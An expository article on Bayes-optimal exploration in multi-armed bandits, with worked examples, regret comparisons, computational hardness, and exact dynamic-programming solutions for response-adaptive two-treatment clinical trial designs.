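# Bayes-Optimal Exploration as a Benchmark, and Why It Is Hard to Compute

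## Beliefs, policies and the meaning of optimal exploration

Bayes-optimal exploration is the best possible way to gather information step by step, given stated beliefs about what might be true. The subject draws on statistics, economics and computer science, and it applies whenever an agent (a person, a program or an organisation) must give something up to learn. A doctor who does not know which of two treatments is better must still choose one for the next patient, and the result will inform the choice for the patient after that. A laboratory with a thousand compounds and money for fifty tests must likewise decide which to test. Both face a *sequential information-gathering task*, in which an agent chooses what to observe one step at a time and can base each choice on what it has seen so far.

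Given an exploration task and prior probabilities for the possible truths, the *Bayes-optimal policy* is the rule that earns the highest average payoff possible. Researchers use it as a benchmark for other learners, including simple heuristics, neural networks, human volunteers and, lately, language models. The calculation must cover every state of knowledge the agent might reach, and the number of these grows so fast that exact answers exist only for small problems and a few larger ones with special structure.

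### Where the problem came from

Thompson (1933), in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*, studied how to judge two treatments from small samples to help plan further research. Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, credits Thompson, a biostatistician at Yale, with the first statement of what people now call the two-armed bandit problem. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, though the medical version came first. An *arm* is one of the options, and each pull gives a random reward from an unknown distribution.

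Allied analysts struggled with the same question during the Second World War. In a passage that Jacko quotes, the mathematician Peter Whittle later recalled a suggestion that the Allies drop the problem over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage". Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the problem again, apparently unaware of Thompson's work, using two coins of unknown bias and no prior probabilities. Robbins found sampling rules whose average winnings approach those from always tossing the better coin in the long run, but left open the question of the best rule for a fixed number of tosses.

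At about the same time, *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) presented a general method for finding the best rules, which optimises a chain of decisions by solving for one at a time. According to Jacko, Bellman applied the method two years later to a bandit with one arm of known success rate and one of unknown rate, where play never ends and later rewards count for less.

### From prior to belief state

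A *prior* is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to the possible hidden truths before any observation. Take a coin whose chance of heads, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1. An agent with a uniform prior gives every value of θ the same weight, which makes heads and tails equally likely on the first toss. Bayes' rule then turns each result into new weights: multiply the weight of every θ by the probability that a coin with that θ would have given the result, and rescale so that the weights again sum to one. A head multiplies each weight by θ, so θ = 0.8 becomes four times as probable as θ = 0.2, and the average of θ moves from 1/2 to 2/3. A tail multiplies each weight by 1 − θ, and the average falls to 1/3. After *h* heads and *t* tails the weight of θ is proportional to θ^*h*(1 − θ)^*t*, and the chance of a head on the next toss is

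$$P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}.$$

In Jacko's interpretation of this formula, a uniform prior is equivalent to two imaginary tosses, one head and one tail, made before the real ones. The order of the real tosses doesn't matter, so the counts of heads and tails contain everything the agent has learned. Bellman and Kalaba developed this idea into a general theory in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes—I* (RAND Corporation, revised February 1959). They describe a learner's state as its physical position together with an "information pattern", and show that for an unknown success rate this pattern reduces from a function to two counts.

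An agent's *belief state* consists of its current probabilities over the hidden truth and anything else that affects future payoffs, such as the number of steps left. The *horizon* is the total number of steps the agent has. A *policy* is a rule that gives the next action for every possible belief state, including those the agent never reaches. A belief also determines the probability of each possible observation after each action, so one can calculate how beliefs may change without knowing the true θ. In *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025) use this to treat a bandit as a Markov decision process (the standard model of choice in which the next state depends only on the present state and action) whose state is the belief.

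### Three kinds of payoff

In Robbins's coin problem, the player receives a dollar for each head in *n* tosses. The whole difficulty is choosing which coin to toss, because a toss used to learn about the worse coin also earns less on average. The player does not have to declare at the end which coin is better. Like a doctor choosing between two treatments, the player earns the payoff while learning.

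The laboratory's situation is different because its tests earn nothing, and what matters is the compound it picks when the money runs out. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) gives an exact treatment of a task of this kind, in which an agent makes a fixed number of observations and then names the hypothesis it thinks is true. The value of the agent's final belief is the probability of the most likely hypothesis.

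In some problems the agent decides when to stop. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, analysed an agent that can at each stage either take a final action or make another observation, with a cost for sampling and a loss for acting wrongly. Robbins mentions a hybrid in which the coin player pays a fixed fee for each toss. The player should then quit once it seems fairly certain that neither coin earns as much as the fee, and Robbins points out that this problem really has three options, the third being to quit.

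### The Bellman equation over belief states

One equation covers all three cases with small changes. Write *V*ₙ(*b*) for the best expected payoff from belief *b* with *n* steps left. When the agent earns as it learns,

$$V_n(b) = \max_a \Big[\, r(b,a) + \sum_o V_{n-1}(b_{a,o})\, P(o \mid b,a) \Big], \qquad V_0(b) = 0.$$

Here *r*(*b*, *a*) is the expected immediate payoff of action *a*, *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) is the probability of seeing *o* after taking *a*, and *b* with the subscripts *a*, *o* is the updated belief that Bayes' rule gives after that observation. For each action, the agent adds the expected immediate payoff to the value of the resulting belief, averaged over the possible observations, and takes the action with the largest total. For a task with only a final decision, we set the immediate payoffs to zero and let *V*₀ be the expected payoff of the best final choice. If each observation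 carries a penalty, we subtract it from the immediate payoff and add "stop and decide" to the list of actions.

This works because of a property Bellman named the principle of optimality. Whatever an optimal policy does first, and whatever the outcome, the rest of the policy must be optimal from the resulting state. One can therefore start at the last step, where the choice is easy, and work back to the first, one belief state at a time. This is *backward recursion*, also called dynamic programming, and the value it computes for the prior and the full horizon is the *optimal value*. *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) gives a small numerical example with two arms, two possible hidden states and discounted rewards, in which the solution shows the beliefs at which the optimal policy switches arms.

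The equation has no term for information. An observation can add to the total only through *V*ₙ₋₁, and only if some possible result would change a later choice. In the coin example, the toss will move the estimate from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, so the average estimate after the toss is still 1/2. An agent that would make the same later choices after heads as after tails therefore expects to gain nothing from seeing the result.

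### An example by hand

Suppose a known option gives an average reward of 0.55 per pull. A second option gives a reward of 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, where θ is unknown and the agent has a uniform prior over it. This is a simplified version of the problem Bellman studied in 1956.

With one pull left, the agent has no later pulls in which to use what it learns, so it picks the option with the higher expected payoff. The known option's expected payoff is 0.55 and the unknown option's is 0.5, so the agent takes the known option.

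With two pulls, taking the known option twice gives 1.100. If the agent instead begins with the unknown option, it expects 0.5 from that pull. Half the time the pull succeeds, the estimate rises to 2/3, and the agent stays. Half the time the pull fails, the estimate drops to 1/3, and the agent goes to the known option for 0.55. The total is

$$0.5 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0.55 = 1.108.$$

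So the optimal first move is to pull the option that looks worse. The agent gives up 0.05 on the first pull, but the chance to switch raises its expected reward on the next pull from 0.55 to 0.608, a gain of 0.058. The margin is thin, and it exists only because the agent returns to the known option after a failure.

With three pulls, the case for exploring is much stronger. If the first pull of the unknown option succeeds, the agent estimates its success rate at 2/3 and pulls it again. If that second pull fails, the estimate returns to 1/2 and the agent switches to the known option. The last two pulls are then worth 2/3 + (2/3)(3/4) + (1/3)(0.55) = 1.350. If the first pull fails, the agent takes the known option twice, which is worth 1.100, because trying the unknown option again would give only 0.883. The optimal value is therefore 0.5 + ½(1.350) + ½(1.100) = 1.725, against 1.650 for an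 agent that always takes the option with the higher mean.

### Regret and the value gap

An *oracle* is an imaginary agent that is told the hidden truth at the start and so has nothing to learn. In the example, it takes the unknown option whenever θ is above 0.55 and the known option otherwise. Its average reward is 0.55 × 0.55 + (1 − 0.55²)/2 = 0.65125 per pull, or 1.3025 for two pulls and 1.954 for three.

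*Regret* is the oracle's expected payoff minus the learner's. Over three pulls, the agent that always takes the higher mean has a regret of 1.954 − 1.650 = 0.304. Even the best possible learner has a regret of 1.954 − 1.725 = 0.229, because it does not know θ at the start. The remaining 0.075 is the part of the agent's regret that a better policy could remove. This is the *value gap*, defined as the optimal value minus the learner's expected payoff.

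Separating avoidable from unavoidable regret matters when judging a learner. Over two pulls the same agent has a regret of 0.2025, of which 0.194 is unavoidable and only 0.008 is avoidable. It played almost optimally, but its regret would suggest that it had missed 16 per cent of the available payoff. Over three pulls about a quarter of its regret is avoidable. Regret alone cannot distinguish these cases, and finding the avoidable part, the value gap, requires the optimal value, which is hard to compute. The oracle is still useful as a bound. Dimitrakakis (2011) notes in *Robust Bayesian reinforcement learning through tight lower bounds* that the oracle's average payoff is never less than the optimal value and the payoff of any actual policy is never more. Sometimes these bounds are close enough to judge a learner without computing the optimal value exactly.

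### Optimal for whom, and for what

A Bayes-optimal policy is optimal relative to a prior, a horizon and a payoff, and changing any of them can change the right action. In the example above, the right action was different with one pull left than with two. Now suppose the prior is different, as if the agent had already seen ten successes and ten failures from the unknown option. Its estimate for that option is still 0.5, but one more success would raise it only to 11/21, or 0.524, which is below the known option's 0.55. With two pulls left, no result from trying the unknown option first would make it the better choice for the second pull, so the agent should take the known option both times.

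If the first pull of the unknown option is a test that earns nothing, and one pull that earns reward follows, the test is worth 0.058. The agent should run it if the fee is lower than that and skip it otherwise.

Dimitrakakis stresses that a Bayes-optimal policy is best if the true environment was drawn at random from the prior. It is not always best for the actual environment, and an agent with a badly wrong prior may do worse than one following a cruder rule. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, adds that a Bayesian agent needs no separate exploration method because the prior determines the optimal learner, but that methods without a prior can cope better with unmodelled changes.

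How the payoff weights future rewards can matter as much as the prior. Many theorists use an infinite horizon with a *discount factor*, a number below 1 that shrinks each later reward, because the best action then no longer depends on the date. Qu and colleagues point to Rothschild's 1974 result that the optimal policy for discounted rewards eventually settles on a single arm, which with positive probability is the wrong one. Settling on one arm is sensible if distant rewards hardly count, but on a long undiscounted horizon, settling on the wrong one makes regret grow in proportion to the number of pulls. Robbins, by contrast, had stated that a learner who wants the best long-run average must keep returning to every arm. The two positions are compatible because they concern different payoffs, so a learner can do worse than a "Bayes-optimal" policy on one objective and better than the same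 policy on another.

### Two other standards

A *worst-case guarantee* does not need a prior. Robbins asked for the rule whose largest possible loss, over all pairs of coins, is smallest compared with always tossing the better coin. Theorists call this criterion minimax regret. One rule he studied is to stay with a coin after a head and switch after a tail. In the long run, this rule loses at most 17.2 cents per toss compared with always tossing the better coin, while picking a coin at random and sticking to it can lose 50 cents.

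In the example with the 0.55 option, the two standards favour different policies. Over two pulls, the Bayes-optimal policy has its largest regret, 0.55, when θ is 0, and always taking the known option has its largest, 0.90, when θ is 1. To minimise its worst-case regret, the agent should randomise, trying the unknown option first with probability 0.62, which keeps regret to at most 0.341 whatever θ is. Averaged over the uniform prior, this randomised policy earns 1.105, slightly less than the optimum of 1.108. The loss in average reward is small here but may be larger in other problems.

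*Expected information gain* is the average fall in uncertainty that an observation will bring, measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. It does not take payoff into account. The first pull of the unknown option brings 0.279 bits about θ, and the known option brings none. An agent that maximised information would therefore pull the unknown option every time and earn, on average, 1.000 over two pulls and 1.500 over three. If the known option's payoff were 0.7 instead of 0.55, the first pull of the unknown option would still bring 0.279 bits. But with two pulls left, that information could not improve the second choice, because even a success would raise the estimate only to 0.667, which is still below 0.7. Information gain makes more sense when the task is to identify something at the end, although in some search games it can be a poor guide even then.

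### Rules of thumb

In practice, most agents follow a heuristic. The *greedy rule* picks the action with the highest expected payoff at the moment, which in the example means choosing the known option forever. An agent following a *one-step rule* considers the next observation but none after it, and picks the action that looks best in terms of either information or the quality of a final choice.

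*Thompson sampling*, which goes back to the 1933 paper, draws one possible truth at random from the current belief and acts as if it were correct. In the example, the agent would try the unknown option on the first pull with probability 0.45, the chance that θ exceeds 0.55. An *upper-confidence-bound* rule adds a bonus for uncertainty to each arm's estimated payoff and takes the arm with the highest total. The bonus shrinks as the arm is pulled more. Murphy gives several versions, including the average plus a multiple of the belief's standard deviation.

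Neither upper confidence bounds nor Thompson sampling is derived from the Bellman equation, as Qu and colleagues point out. Upper confidence bounds grew out of work by Lai and Robbins in 1985. Thompson sampling received little attention for most of the twentieth century, until studies around 2010 found that it often matched or beat upper confidence bounds. The expected payoffs below are for the 0.55 example, and the upper-confidence-bound rule uses a bonus of one standard deviation.

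| Policy | Two pulls | Three pulls |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1.3025 | 1.954 |
| Bayes-optimal | 1.108 | 1.725 |
| Greedy | 1.100 | 1.650 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.074 | 1.634 |
| Upper confidence bound | 1.000 | 1.600 |

Both exploring rules do worse than the greedy one here because neither accounts for how few pulls remain. Each may try the unknown option on the last pull, when the result can't improve any later choice. On long horizons the order changes, because the greedy agent never tries the unknown option and so loses 0.101 per pull to the oracle indefinitely, while Qu and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the total regret of Thompson sampling grows no faster than the square root of the number of pulls. A ranking of heuristics from a single horizon may therefore not hold at other horizons.

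### What "hard to compute" means

Computer scientists measure difficulty by how the running time grows with the size of the problem. If the time grows as a fixed power of the size *n*, say *n*³, they call the algorithm polynomial and regard the problem as manageable. If the time doubles with each unit added to the size, the algorithm soon becomes too slow to use. At a billion operations a second, a problem of size 50 takes about a tenth of a millisecond with *n*³ operations and 13 days with 2ⁿ. A problem of size 100 takes a millisecond with *n*³ operations and about 40 trillion years with 2ⁿ.

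NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it is slow to find. One example is whether some route visits all the towns on a list within a given distance, since it is easy to add up the length of a proposed route. A problem is *NP-hard* if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists, though this is unproved.

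PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP and probably much more, and a *PSPACE-hard* problem is at least as hard as everything in it. The typical case is deciding whether a player can force a win in a game, choosing each move in response to the opponent's last one. Exploration has the same structure, with chance in place of the opponent. The agent picks an action, receives an observation, and picks again. One cannot even check a proposed policy quickly, since written out in full it may need an entry for every history that could occur.

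These labels describe the worst cases in a family of problems as the problems grow. A laptop may solve a small problem from a hard family in a second. A bandit with a few arms is easy at short horizons, though the number of belief states rises steeply with each arm. Problems with more structure are harder. Murphy calls optimal play "provably intractable" in contextual bandits, where the agent receives some facts about the current case before each choice. Dimitrakakis says the same of finding the best policy in an unknown environment, even when the agent has only a finite list of candidate environments.

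A problem that is hard to solve exactly may still have a good approximation. For some hard problems there is a fast algorithm with a proven *approximation ratio*, which is the fraction of the optimal value it is guaranteed to achieve or, when a quantity is to be minimized, the factor by which its result may exceed the minimum. For example, an algorithm with a ratio of one half achieves at least half of the optimal value on every problem in the family, including those whose optimal value nobody can work out.

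## Two treatments and a fixed number of patients

The simplest trial in which the doctor can learn about both options has two treatments, A and B, and a known number of patients, *T*, who arrive one at a time. Each patient gets one treatment, which either works or does not, and the doctor sees the result before the next patient arrives. A works with probability θ_A and B with probability θ_B, and both probabilities are unknown and stay the same throughout the trial. The doctor wants to maximize the expected number of successes among the *T* patients, counting all patients equally.

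Few real trials have this aim. The usual randomised trial gives each treatment to half the patients whatever the results so far, because it is meant to guide the treatment of later patients. The case for learning and treating at once is strongest in rare diseases, where the trial may include a large share of all patients with the disease, as Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie (2024) point out in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials*. The problem is also useful for studying exploration, because a desktop computer can solve it exactly at realistic sizes.

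### From four counts to a policy

Take a uniform prior for each success rate, independent of the other, so that a result on A carries no information about B. The belief then consists of four counts: successes and failures on A, and successes and failures on B. Write them as *s*_A, *f*_A, *s*_B and *f*_B. As with the coin, the estimate for A is *m*_A = (*s*_A + 1)/(*s*_A + *f*_A + 2), and *m*_B has the same form. The number of patients left, *n*, is *T* minus the sum of the counts, so for a given *T* the four numbers fix the whole belief state. The Bellman equation becomes

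$$V_n(s_A,f_A,s_B,f_B)=\max\begin{cases} m_A\,[1+V_{n-1}(s_A+1,f_A,s_B,f_B)]+(1-m_A)\,V_{n-1}(s_A,f_A+1,s_B,f_B)\\ m_B\,[1+V_{n-1}(s_A,f_A,s_B+1,f_B)]+(1-m_B)\,V_{n-1}(s_A,f_A,s_B,f_B+1)\end{cases}$$

with *V*₀ = 0. The upper line is the value of treating the next patient with A, and the lower line the value of treating with B.

A trial of three patients is small enough to solve by hand. Backward recursion starts with the third patient, when two results are in. Ten sets of counts are possible at that point, and in each the best choice is the treatment with the higher estimated success rate. After two successes on A, the last patient has a 3/4 chance of success on A. After one success and one failure on A, the two treatments tie at 1/2. They tie at 2/3 after one success on each, and at 1/3 after one failure on each.

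Suppose the first patient got A and it worked. Giving A to the second patient too yields 2/3 expected successes for that patient, plus 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 for the third, for a total of 1.333. Switching to B yields 1/2 + 2/3 = 1.167, so the doctor should stay with A. If A failed on the first patient, using it again yields 0.833 and switching to B yields 1.000, so the doctor should switch. The same values apply with A and B swapped if the first patient got B. Either treatment is equally good for the first patient, and the expected total for the whole trial is 1/2 + ½(1.333) + ½(1.000) = 1.667 successes. Choosing by coin toss would average 1.5, and the oracle would average 2, because the larger of two uniform rates averages 2/3.

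With three patients the greedy rule does as well as the optimal policy, but with four a difference appears. Suppose A has one success and one failure, nobody has had B, and two patients remain. Both estimates are 1/2, so the greedy rule allows either treatment. But the recursion gives A a value of 1.050 and B a value of 1.083, because one result would change B's estimate more than A's.

Little is known in general about the shape of the optimal policy. The one firm result Jacko reports, which Berry proved in 1972, is that after a treatment succeeds, the optimal policy gives it to the next patient too. The policy does not always switch after a failure, because one failure need not outweigh a long run of successes. No formula is known for the rest of the policy, so it has to be computed numerically.

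### How many belief states there are

Keeping only the counts greatly reduces the computation. Each patient adds one of four possible records (A or B, success or failure), so a trial of 100 patients has 4⁹⁹, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹, possible histories by the time the last patient arrives. By contrast, the whole trial has only a few million possible sets of counts.

To find the exact number, consider *K* treatments. A belief state with at least one patient still to treat splits the other *T* − 1 patients among 2*K* + 1 groups: the successes and failures on each treatment, and those who have not yet arrived. The number of ways to do this is

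$$\binom{T+2K-1}{2K}.$$

For three patients and two treatments, the formula gives 15, which matches the 1 + 4 + 10 states in the example. The table shows the result for 100 patients.

| Treatments | Belief states at *T* = 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 million |
| 3 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | 4.3 × 10¹³ |

With two treatments the count grows roughly as *T*⁴/24, so doubling the number of patients multiplies the work by about 16. That is polynomial growth, and manageable. Adding treatments is much worse because each one raises the exponent by two. A trial with three treatments and 100 patients has about as many belief states as one with two treatments and 440 patients. (For a different payoff, in which later rewards count for less, the Gittins index avoids this growth by scoring each arm separately.)

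Reducing the history to counts also relies on the model's assumptions. If success depended on the patient's age, or if the rates drifted during the trial, the four numbers would leave out relevant information. Even a delay between treatment and result enlarges the state. In Jacko's general model, the state takes eight numbers, including the number of patients on each treatment whose results are outstanding.

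### How far computers have got

The earliest program for two unknown arms in Jacko's survey, Steck's from 1964, handled 25 patients on a Univac 1105 with 54 kilobytes of memory. Berry reached 100 in 1978. After that, published trial sizes grew little, although computers became vastly faster. Among the later papers in the survey, none before 2019 reported results for more than 150 patients, and the largest trial any of them described as feasible had 240. Some authors thought the limit was fundamental. A 2019 textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári called the Bayes-optimal policy "hopelessly intractable" even in fairly benign settings. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* (Williamson, Jacko and colleagues, 2017) had put the limit at 3,500 patients on the world's leading supercomputer, which had 1.3 petabytes of memory.

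Jacko then wrote a program in Julia that solved the problem for 4,440 patients on a personal computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. At that size, the formula above gives 16 trillion belief states. For 300 patients the program took 1.6 seconds, while an earlier program by colleagues, also in Julia, took about 640. Jacko estimates that a standard laptop or desktop takes a few minutes for about 1,000 patients, a few hours for 2,000 and a few days for 4,000.

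Memory limits the number of patients the program can handle. If the user wants only the optimal value and the best first action, the program can overwrite the values for each stage of the trial once it has computed the stage before. With 100 patients, it then stores at most 171,700 of the 4.4 million values at once. Storing the best action for every state, so that a doctor could look up what to do at any point, takes far more memory, and on the same machine the limit was 1,440 patients. The size of the full policy grows as the fourth power of *T*, so ten times the memory would raise that limit by a factor of only about 1.8.

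A benchmark mostly needs the optimal value, so the higher limit is the relevant one. For the uniform prior, Jacko found that the optimal policy's regret rises slowly with the size of the trial and is about 5 successes at 3,000 patients. The oracle averages 2,000 successes in a trial of that size, so the optimal policy averages about 1,995.

### Heuristics against the optimum

The same recursion computes the exact expected payoff of any fixed rule for choosing treatments if the rule's choice replaces the maximum. For the payoff at particular success rates, those rates also replace the estimates. The usual alternative is simulation, but it is noisy. With 1,200 patients and a success rate of 0.9, even the oracle's total has a standard deviation of about 10 across trials, which is larger than the differences between good rules. Jacko therefore computed every score exactly.

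The comparison covers four pairs of true success rates, each with a difference of 0.2. One group of contestants uses upper confidence bounds. After *t* patients, these rules choose the treatment with the highest value of

$$\frac{s}{s+f}+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\,\ln(t+1)}{s+f}},$$

where *s* and *f* are that treatment's successes and failures and α sets the size of the bonus. The original version has α = 2, and theoretical guarantees exist for α above 1. Jacko found by experiment that about 0.18 worked best. Another contestant, which Jacko put together from older ideas, gives each patient the treatment with fewer failures so far, for the first √(4*T*) patients, and then follows the greedy rule. The knowledge gradient is a one-step rule that plans as if learning would stop after the next patient. The table gives each rule's regret, in successes, for 1,200 patients.

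| Rule | Rates 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.7 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal allocation | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Greedy | 6.98 | 36.2 | 54.4 | 74.3 |
| Upper confidence bound, α = 2 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 28.6 | 28.5 |
| Upper confidence bound, α = 1 | 18.4 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Upper confidence bound, α = 0.18 | 4.95 | 5.85 | 7.45 | 6.04 |
| Fewest failures, then greedy | 6.29 | 7.26 | 6.77 | 3.70 |
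| Knowledge gradient | 2.89 | 11.1 | 24.1 | 37.9 |
| Bayes-optimal (uniform prior) | 4.16 | 4.92 | 4.65 | 2.54 |

The treatments differ by 0.2, so dividing a regret by 0.2 gives the expected number of patients on the worse treatment. With rates of 0.7 and 0.9, the optimal policy gives the worse treatment to about 13 of 1,200 patients, the original upper-confidence-bound rule to about 140, and equal allocation to 600.

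In Jacko's summary, the textbook confidence-bound rules have five to ten times the optimum's regret and the tuned rule has about twice. The table's ranges are wider, at 3.7 to 11 times for the textbook rules and 1.2 to 2.4 times for the tuned one. The comparison is uneven because the optimal policy uses the horizon and a prior, and the textbook rules use neither. The ratio also depends on the size of the trial. With 60 patients, the α = 2 rule has only about twice the optimum's regret. A rule with a high ratio can also lose few successes in absolute terms. At the highest pair of rates, the α = 2 rule loses 28.5 successes, which is under 3 per cent of the 1,080 that the oracle expects.

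The rule that starts with the fewest failures is perhaps the most surprising entry, because a nurse could apply it with a tally sheet, yet its regret is only about 1.5 times the optimum's in all four columns. Jacko chose the length of its first stage after a small numerical study and tuned α = 0.18 in another rule by experiment, so both rules may do somewhat worse on other problems.

In the last column, the optimal policy's regret falls slightly as the trial grows, from 2.64 at 660 patients to 2.54 at 1,200. This is consistent with Lai and Robbins's theorem that regret must eventually grow with the logarithm of the number of patients, because the theorem describes the limit of very long trials and does not rule out a decline over a finite range. The optimal policy is also different for each trial length, so these values do not show how one policy's regret changes as a trial gets longer.

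### Optimal on average, beaten at some truths

In the first column of the table the knowledge gradient loses 2.89 successes and the Bayes-optimal policy loses 4.16. Jacko counts the belief that the Bayes-optimal design must be best in every case among the myths about this problem. If *R*(π, θ) is the regret of policy π when the true pair of rates is θ, the Bayes-optimal policy minimises only the average

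$$\int R(\pi,\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

where *p* is the prior. No other policy can have lower regret at every θ, since its average would then be lower as well. At a single θ, beating the optimum is easy. A doctor who gives everyone B has no regret at all whenever B is the better treatment. With 1,200 patients and rates of 0.7 and 0.9, however, the same doctor loses 240 successes if A is the better one.

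The knowledge gradient has a milder form of the same tradeoff. It loses 1.3 fewer successes than the optimal policy when the success rates are 0.1 and 0.3, but 35 more when they are 0.7 and 0.9. Its average regret over the four columns is 19.0, compared with 4.1 for the optimal policy.

The greedy rule is the clearest example of why low rates favour rules that explore little. Under a uniform prior, an untried treatment has an estimate of 1/2. If the true rates are 0.1 and 0.3, the estimate for whichever treatment the rule tries first soon falls below 1/2, and the rule switches to the other without any deliberate exploration. If the rates are 0.7 and 0.9 and the rule starts with the worse treatment, that treatment succeeds most of the time. Its estimate usually stays above 1/2, and the better treatment may never be tried. In small trials of the low-rate case, the greedy rule beats the optimal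 policy, with a regret of 1.84 against 2.02 at 60 patients. The optimal policy does worse there because it keeps testing in case a treatment works 80 or 90 per cent of the time, which is possible under the uniform prior but false in this case.

A benchmark's prior must match the problems used to test the learners. The uniform prior gives a probability of only 0.09 to both rates being below 0.3. If all the test problems had rates in that range, a learner could outscore the "optimal" policy for the uniform prior even if that policy had been calculated correctly. Recomputing the optimum for a prior confined to low rates fixes this. The counts still describe the belief, and only the formula for the estimates changes. When the problems are drawn from the prior, no learner can beat the optimum in expectation, and a higher score over a finite set of trials is luck.

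A confident prior does more damage when it is wrong. Baas and colleagues considered 200 patients and a prior equivalent to 100 earlier patients on each treatment, with average success rates of 0.3 for the control and 0.6 for the new treatment. When the true rates were instead 0.3 and 0.2, the design that was optimal for the prior put only about 5 per cent of patients on the control, the least that its built-in randomisation allowed. As a safeguard, they required the design to achieve a fixed share of the highest expected successes possible under a uniform prior. Requiring 100 per cent reduced the expected successes under the confident prior only from 117 to 115.

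### What trial designers object to

A doctor might well accept the optimal policy's 13 patients on the worse treatment, but so few patients make it hard to show that the treatments differ. With 13 patients and a true rate of 0.7, the estimate for that treatment has a standard error of about 0.13, which is large next to the difference of 0.2 that the trial should detect. For the final test to have high *power*, the probability of detecting a real difference, both groups need a reasonable number of patients. The estimated difference between the treatments can also be biased.

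Another objection is that the optimal policy does not randomise, except possibly to break ties. Staff who know the results so far can therefore work out which treatment comes next and may, even unconsciously, steer particular patients towards or away from it. Randomisation prevents this and helps keep the two groups comparable. When allocation depends on past results, trends over time can also bias the comparison, for instance if patients who enrol later are less ill.

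Part of the dispute is about whose outcomes count. Power matters because other patients will receive the treatment after the trial. Berry and Eick, whose 1995 design Baas and colleagues describe, include those patients in the payoff. Their recursion maximises the successes in the trial plus those of a fixed number of later patients, all of whom receive one treatment. In the notation above, *V*₀ changes from zero to the number of later patients multiplied by the higher of the two final estimates. The more later patients there are, the more the policy explores to find out which treatment is better. This answers the ethical point, but a regulator who asks for a fixed error rate will not accept a weighted sum in its place.

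### Adding constraints to the recursion

Randomisation is the easiest requirement to add. In a design that Cheng and Berry proposed in 2007, the doctor chooses probabilities instead of treatments, for example 0.9 for the favoured treatment and 0.1 for the other. The recursion is the same, except that each line of the maximum becomes a weighted average of the two original lines. Williamson and colleagues used this version and added a penalty equal to the total number of patients whenever either treatment ended up with fewer than 15 per cent of them. The penalty keeps both groups at a usable size, but it controls power only indirectly.

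Baas and colleagues impose the requirements directly. Their basic design maximises expected successes while keeping the *type I error rate*, the probability that the test finds a difference where there is none, below one limit and the power above another. Both are averages over a prior. The recursion works with a single prior, but the two requirements need different ones, because type I errors arise only if the treatments are equally good.

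A property of the counts solves this. The probability of finishing with given counts is the product of two factors. One depends only on the policy, and the other only on the success rates. Moving from one prior to another changes only the second factor, so the change is a known weight for each set of final counts, whatever the policy. Let *w*(*x*) be the probability of the results *x* if the treatments are equally good, divided by their probability under the main prior. The recursion can then start from

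$$V_0(x)=s(x)+\mathbf{1}[x\text{ is significant}]\,\big(\lambda_1-\lambda_0\,w(x)\big),$$

where *s*(*x*) is the total number of successes, the indicator is 1 if the final test finds a difference, and λ₀ and λ₁ are prices on type I errors and on power. This version counts the successes at the end of the trial instead of one by one, which, as Jacko proved, does not change the optimal policy. For fixed prices, a single backward recursion finds the best policy. If that policy breaks a limit, the algorithm raises the corresponding price and solves the problem again.

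The method needs many recursions instead of one, but it is still feasible on a laptop. For 75 patients it took 7.4 seconds and gave 46.9 expected successes, compared with 0.2 seconds and 45.3 successes for the penalty design. For 200 patients it took about five minutes. In either case, stopping the search early could have lost at most about 0.01 per cent of the optimal value. The table compares expected successes among 200 patients under the uniform prior. The first and last rows follow directly from the prior.

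| Design for 200 patients | Expected successes |
|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 100 |
| Limit on estimation error, close to that of equal randomisation | 113 |
| Penalty for small groups | 122 |
| Limits on type I error, power and estimation error | 123 |
| Limits on type I error and power | 128 |
| Oracle | 133 |

The last constrained design has almost the power of equal randomisation and recovers most of the difference in expected successes between equal randomisation and the oracle, but it estimates the treatment difference less accurately than the penalty design. When Baas and colleagues also required an estimation error close to the penalty design's, the expected successes fell to 123 and the computation took more than five hours. The penalty design falls six successes short of the best design with limits on type I error and power, but only one short of the best design that must also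 estimate about as accurately.

A separate problem is that ordinary significance tests can have badly wrong error rates when allocation depends on earlier results. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 50-patient trial could have a type I error rate of 82.2 per cent under one adaptive design, which aimed for power rather than successes. An exact test avoids this by computing the actual distribution of the final counts. If the two treatments are equally good, the distribution of the counts, given the total number of successes, does not depend on the unknown common success rate. One forward pass through the belief states therefore gives a valid threshold for each total. *Exact statistical analysis for response-adaptive clinical trials* (Baas, Jacko and Villar, 2025) gives a general method for running such tests in two-armed trials.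 Its implementation handles up to 1,000 participants, compared with an earlier limit of around 100.

Baas, Pin and colleagues combined these tests with the constrained recursion and reversed the objective. Their designs maximise average power while limiting the type I error rate, both on average and at 21 particular success rates. The best design also required that, on average, at least half the patients get the better treatment. In trials of 50 and 250 patients, it had substantially more power than equal allocation and gave more patients the better treatment. With a randomisation test, which compares the result with what other random allocations would have produced, the constrained designs had less power than some older adaptive ones.

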